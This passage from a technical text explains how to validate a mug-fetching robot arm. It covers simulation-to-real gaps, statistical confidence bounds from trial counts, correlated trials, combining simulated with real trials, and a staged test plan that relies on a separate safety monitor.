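The method needs a measure of how close each scene came to failure, but when a planner finds no path, the result shows only that it failed. Gao therefore used ordinary simulation to estimate the rate of planning and execution failures, which was 0.74%. Adding this to the rate estimated by the method gives an upper limit on the whole system's failure rate, and planning and execution failures account for nearly all of it.

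Testing components separately can miss failures that occur when small errors in one component cause the next to fail. Gao therefore fed realistic key-point errors into the planning test. The failure rate was 0.74% with these errors and 0.68% with perfect key points. Each estimate is based on 100 failures, so chance could easily explain the difference.

These rates come from a narrow simulation with one mug shape and images of handwritten digits as surface patterns. To save time, Gao also replaced the robot's vision network with a faster one whose average error was 1.3 cm instead of 0.4 cm. Gao stresses that a failure rate is meaningful only if the simulated inputs match those the robot will encounter.

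Hardware faults need their own tests. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, built a simulator that can shut down a motor, make a joint sensor drift or weaken the gripper mid-motion. They multiply the probability that a fault causes harm by the severity of the harm, so spilling hot coffee near someone counts for more than spilling iced water. Their method assumes a fault has happened and does not estimate how often faults occur.

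### How closely simulation matches the robot

A simulator can rank robot control systems correctly and still give the wrong success rates. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five systems on 45 table layouts, both in simulation and on a low-cost arm. The systems ranked in the same order in both, but every system succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 cases a system succeeded in simulation but failed on the arm, and in 10 cases the reverse happened. The extra failures on the arm were partly due to the real plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easily knocked out of place.

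Simulated success can be lower than real success, so Hickok's recommendation to treat it as an upper bound does not hold for every simulator. In *SimFoundry* (2026), simulated success was far below real success, and in *DREAM* (2026) it was usually 7 to 14 points lower.

| Source | System and task | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | GR00T N1.7, table-top tasks | 56% | 24% |
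| Hickok | Galaxea 0.5, table-top tasks | 67% | 53% |
| *SimFoundry* | π₀, stacking dishes | 34% | 100% |
| *SimFoundry* | π₀.₅, putting away a marker | 20% | 60% |

The rankings on both *SimFoundry* tasks still agreed with the real ones. Simulation is therefore better suited to choosing between two versions of a cost function than to predicting how often either will drop a mug. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends that every report of simulated results state whether anyone ran matching real trials, and how many.

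When the real arm fails, a replay in simulation can help locate the fault. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the scene and repeats the action. If the simulated action fails in the same way, the robot's learned model made a wrong prediction, and more simulated training data may correct it. If the simulated action succeeds, the simulator differs from reality in a way that affects the outcome, and training on more simulated data may not fix the fault.

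### What a count of physical trials shows

Suppose the arm fetches a mug in 20 of 20 trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 13.9% for 20 trials. A robot with a higher failure rate would pass all 20 less than 5% of the time, so the result shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is above about 86%. *Physical AI* (2026) also gives the two-sided version, which divides the 5% between the two ends of the range and lowers the figure to 83.2%.

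After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. A single failure in the n trials raises the limit by more than half.

| Trials | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
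| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Comparing two robots takes more trials than most experiments include. *Physical AI* calculates that engineers need about 356 trials of each robot to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Grading each attempt by how far it got, instead of as pass or fail, can reduce this number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 graded ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test for graded scores that lets engineers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Graded scores show which robot makes more progress, but they do not reduce the number of trials needed to show that the arm rarely hits anything.

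These formulas assume independent trials. Suppose engineers test five mugs 20 times each and see no failures. If the outcome depends mostly on the mug, the 100 trials are closer to five, and failures could still occur with up to 45% of mugs. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per mug and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same mug. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces these 100 trials to about 34. Testing 100 mugs once each would avoid the problem.

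Engineers also need to fix the number of trials in advance and count every test. A robot that fails one attempt in ten has a 12% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. If the engineers run this 20-trial test five times, making an adjustment after each failed test that doesn't improve the robot, the chance of at least one perfect test rises to about 48%.

A success rate can include attempts that caused harm, so *MANIGUARD* (2026) records both whether each attempt succeeded and whether it was safe. An arm that knocks over a bowl before delivering a mug has succeeded unsafely. Stopping in front of a crowded shelf is a safe failure.

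### Combining simulated and real trials

A few real trials can correct the bias in many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some scenes both on the robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. In its simplest form, their estimate is

real success ≈ average of the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

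Suppose the arm succeeds in 42 of 60 real trials (70%), the simulator predicts success in 48 of the same 60 scenes (80%), and 76% of 700 further simulations succeed. The correction is 70% − 80%, or −10 points, so the estimate is 76% minus 10 points, or 66%. This is lower than the 70% observed on the robot because the 60 scenes were slightly easier in simulation than the wider set.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the confidence interval for one policy was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 using the real trials alone. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken about a third more real trials. The correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.72. In another test, where the correlation was about −0.05, simulation gave no benefit.

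The method helps only if the differences between paired real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. If the real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. Engineers can measure the correlation on a small set of pairs before they build thousands of simulated scenes.

Extra simulations cannot remove the uncertainty in the paired trials, and that uncertainty matters most for rare failures. Suppose that in 60 pairs, the simulated arm never succeeded when the real arm hit the shelf. Such cases could still make up 4.9% of attempts.

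### A validation plan for the mug task

Suppose a company wants an arm to fetch mugs from shelves in office kitchens. The mugs are rigid and weigh up to 0.6 kg with their contents. A conventional monitor, separate from the learned cost function, limits the arm's speed and keeps it a minimum distance from people. The company will accept collisions with the shelf or another dish in at most 1% of attempts, and dropped or wrong mugs in at most 5%. These limits and the numbers of trials below are examples.

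| Step | Claim it supports | Result that stops deployment | Changes that require a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collision distance:** plan 3,000 motions on new simulated shelves, half of them with a mug in the gripper, and check each whole path with exact geometry | Fewer than 0.1% of plans collide if the camera has measured the shelf correctly | Any collision | Distance network, safety margin, planner, gripper, type of shelf |
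| **Grasp cost:** simulate 1,000 grasps rated at about 90% on mugs absent from training | Grasps rated 90% succeed about 90% of the time on new mugs | Success below 85% | Grasp network, finger pads, camera, type of mug |
| **Search budget:** run 200 fixed scenes at several budgets | Searching up to the chosen limit does not make plans worse | A clear fall in success at or below the limit | Any cost term or weight, planner, search limit |
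| **Failure search:** vary weight, friction, lighting and clutter, and inject hardware faults | Engineers have found and dealt with the failures this search can reach | Any failure that could injure someone despite the monitor | Any change to the robot, or a new kind of failure in real trials |
| **Protective stop:** send the real arm its fastest permitted commands with the heaviest mug while a test dummy approaches | The monitor stops the arm in time in the tested cases, whatever the planner commands | Any late stop | Monitor, its sensors, brakes, top speed, heaviest load |
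| **Physical trials:** fetch 100 different mugs three times each, in new arrangements | Collisions below 1% and drops or wrong mugs below 5%, each with 95% confidence | Any collision, or more than 8 drops and wrong mugs | Any change that can alter the arm's motion or grip |

The 100 mugs should be a random sample from the kitchens where the arm will work, because the limits apply only to the population the engineers sampled. Testing each mug three times makes the limits slightly less precise than testing 300 different mugs once. With a correlation of 0.1 between trials of the same mug, 300 trials without a collision support a limit of about 1.2% instead of 1%, so a company that needs a 1% limit should test more mugs.

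A robot that is acceptable but close to the limit will often fail the last test. If its true rate of drops and wrong mugs is 3%, it fails more than half the time, whereas a robot with a true rate of 1% almost certainly passes. The company can reduce the risk that an acceptable robot fails by planning a longer test from the start, but not by adding trials after a bad result.

At two minutes each, 300 trials take 10 hours. Showing that the arm injures someone in fewer than one in 100,000 attempts would take about 300,000 trials, or 10,000 hours, and would expose people to the danger under test. The case for human safety therefore has to rest on the monitor. Engineers can calculate the monitor's reliability from its parts, as machinery standards require.

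Retraining the grasp network does not affect the protective stop, so engineers need not repeat that test. They do need to repeat the tests of the grasp cost, search budget and failure search, and then the physical trials. They also need to repeat the collision test if the new grasps lead the arm into different parts of the shelf. Rerunning the scenes that failed before shows whether the old failures are gone, but a retrained network can also fail on mugs it used to handle well, so each repeat needs newly drawn scenes and mugs alongside the old ones.
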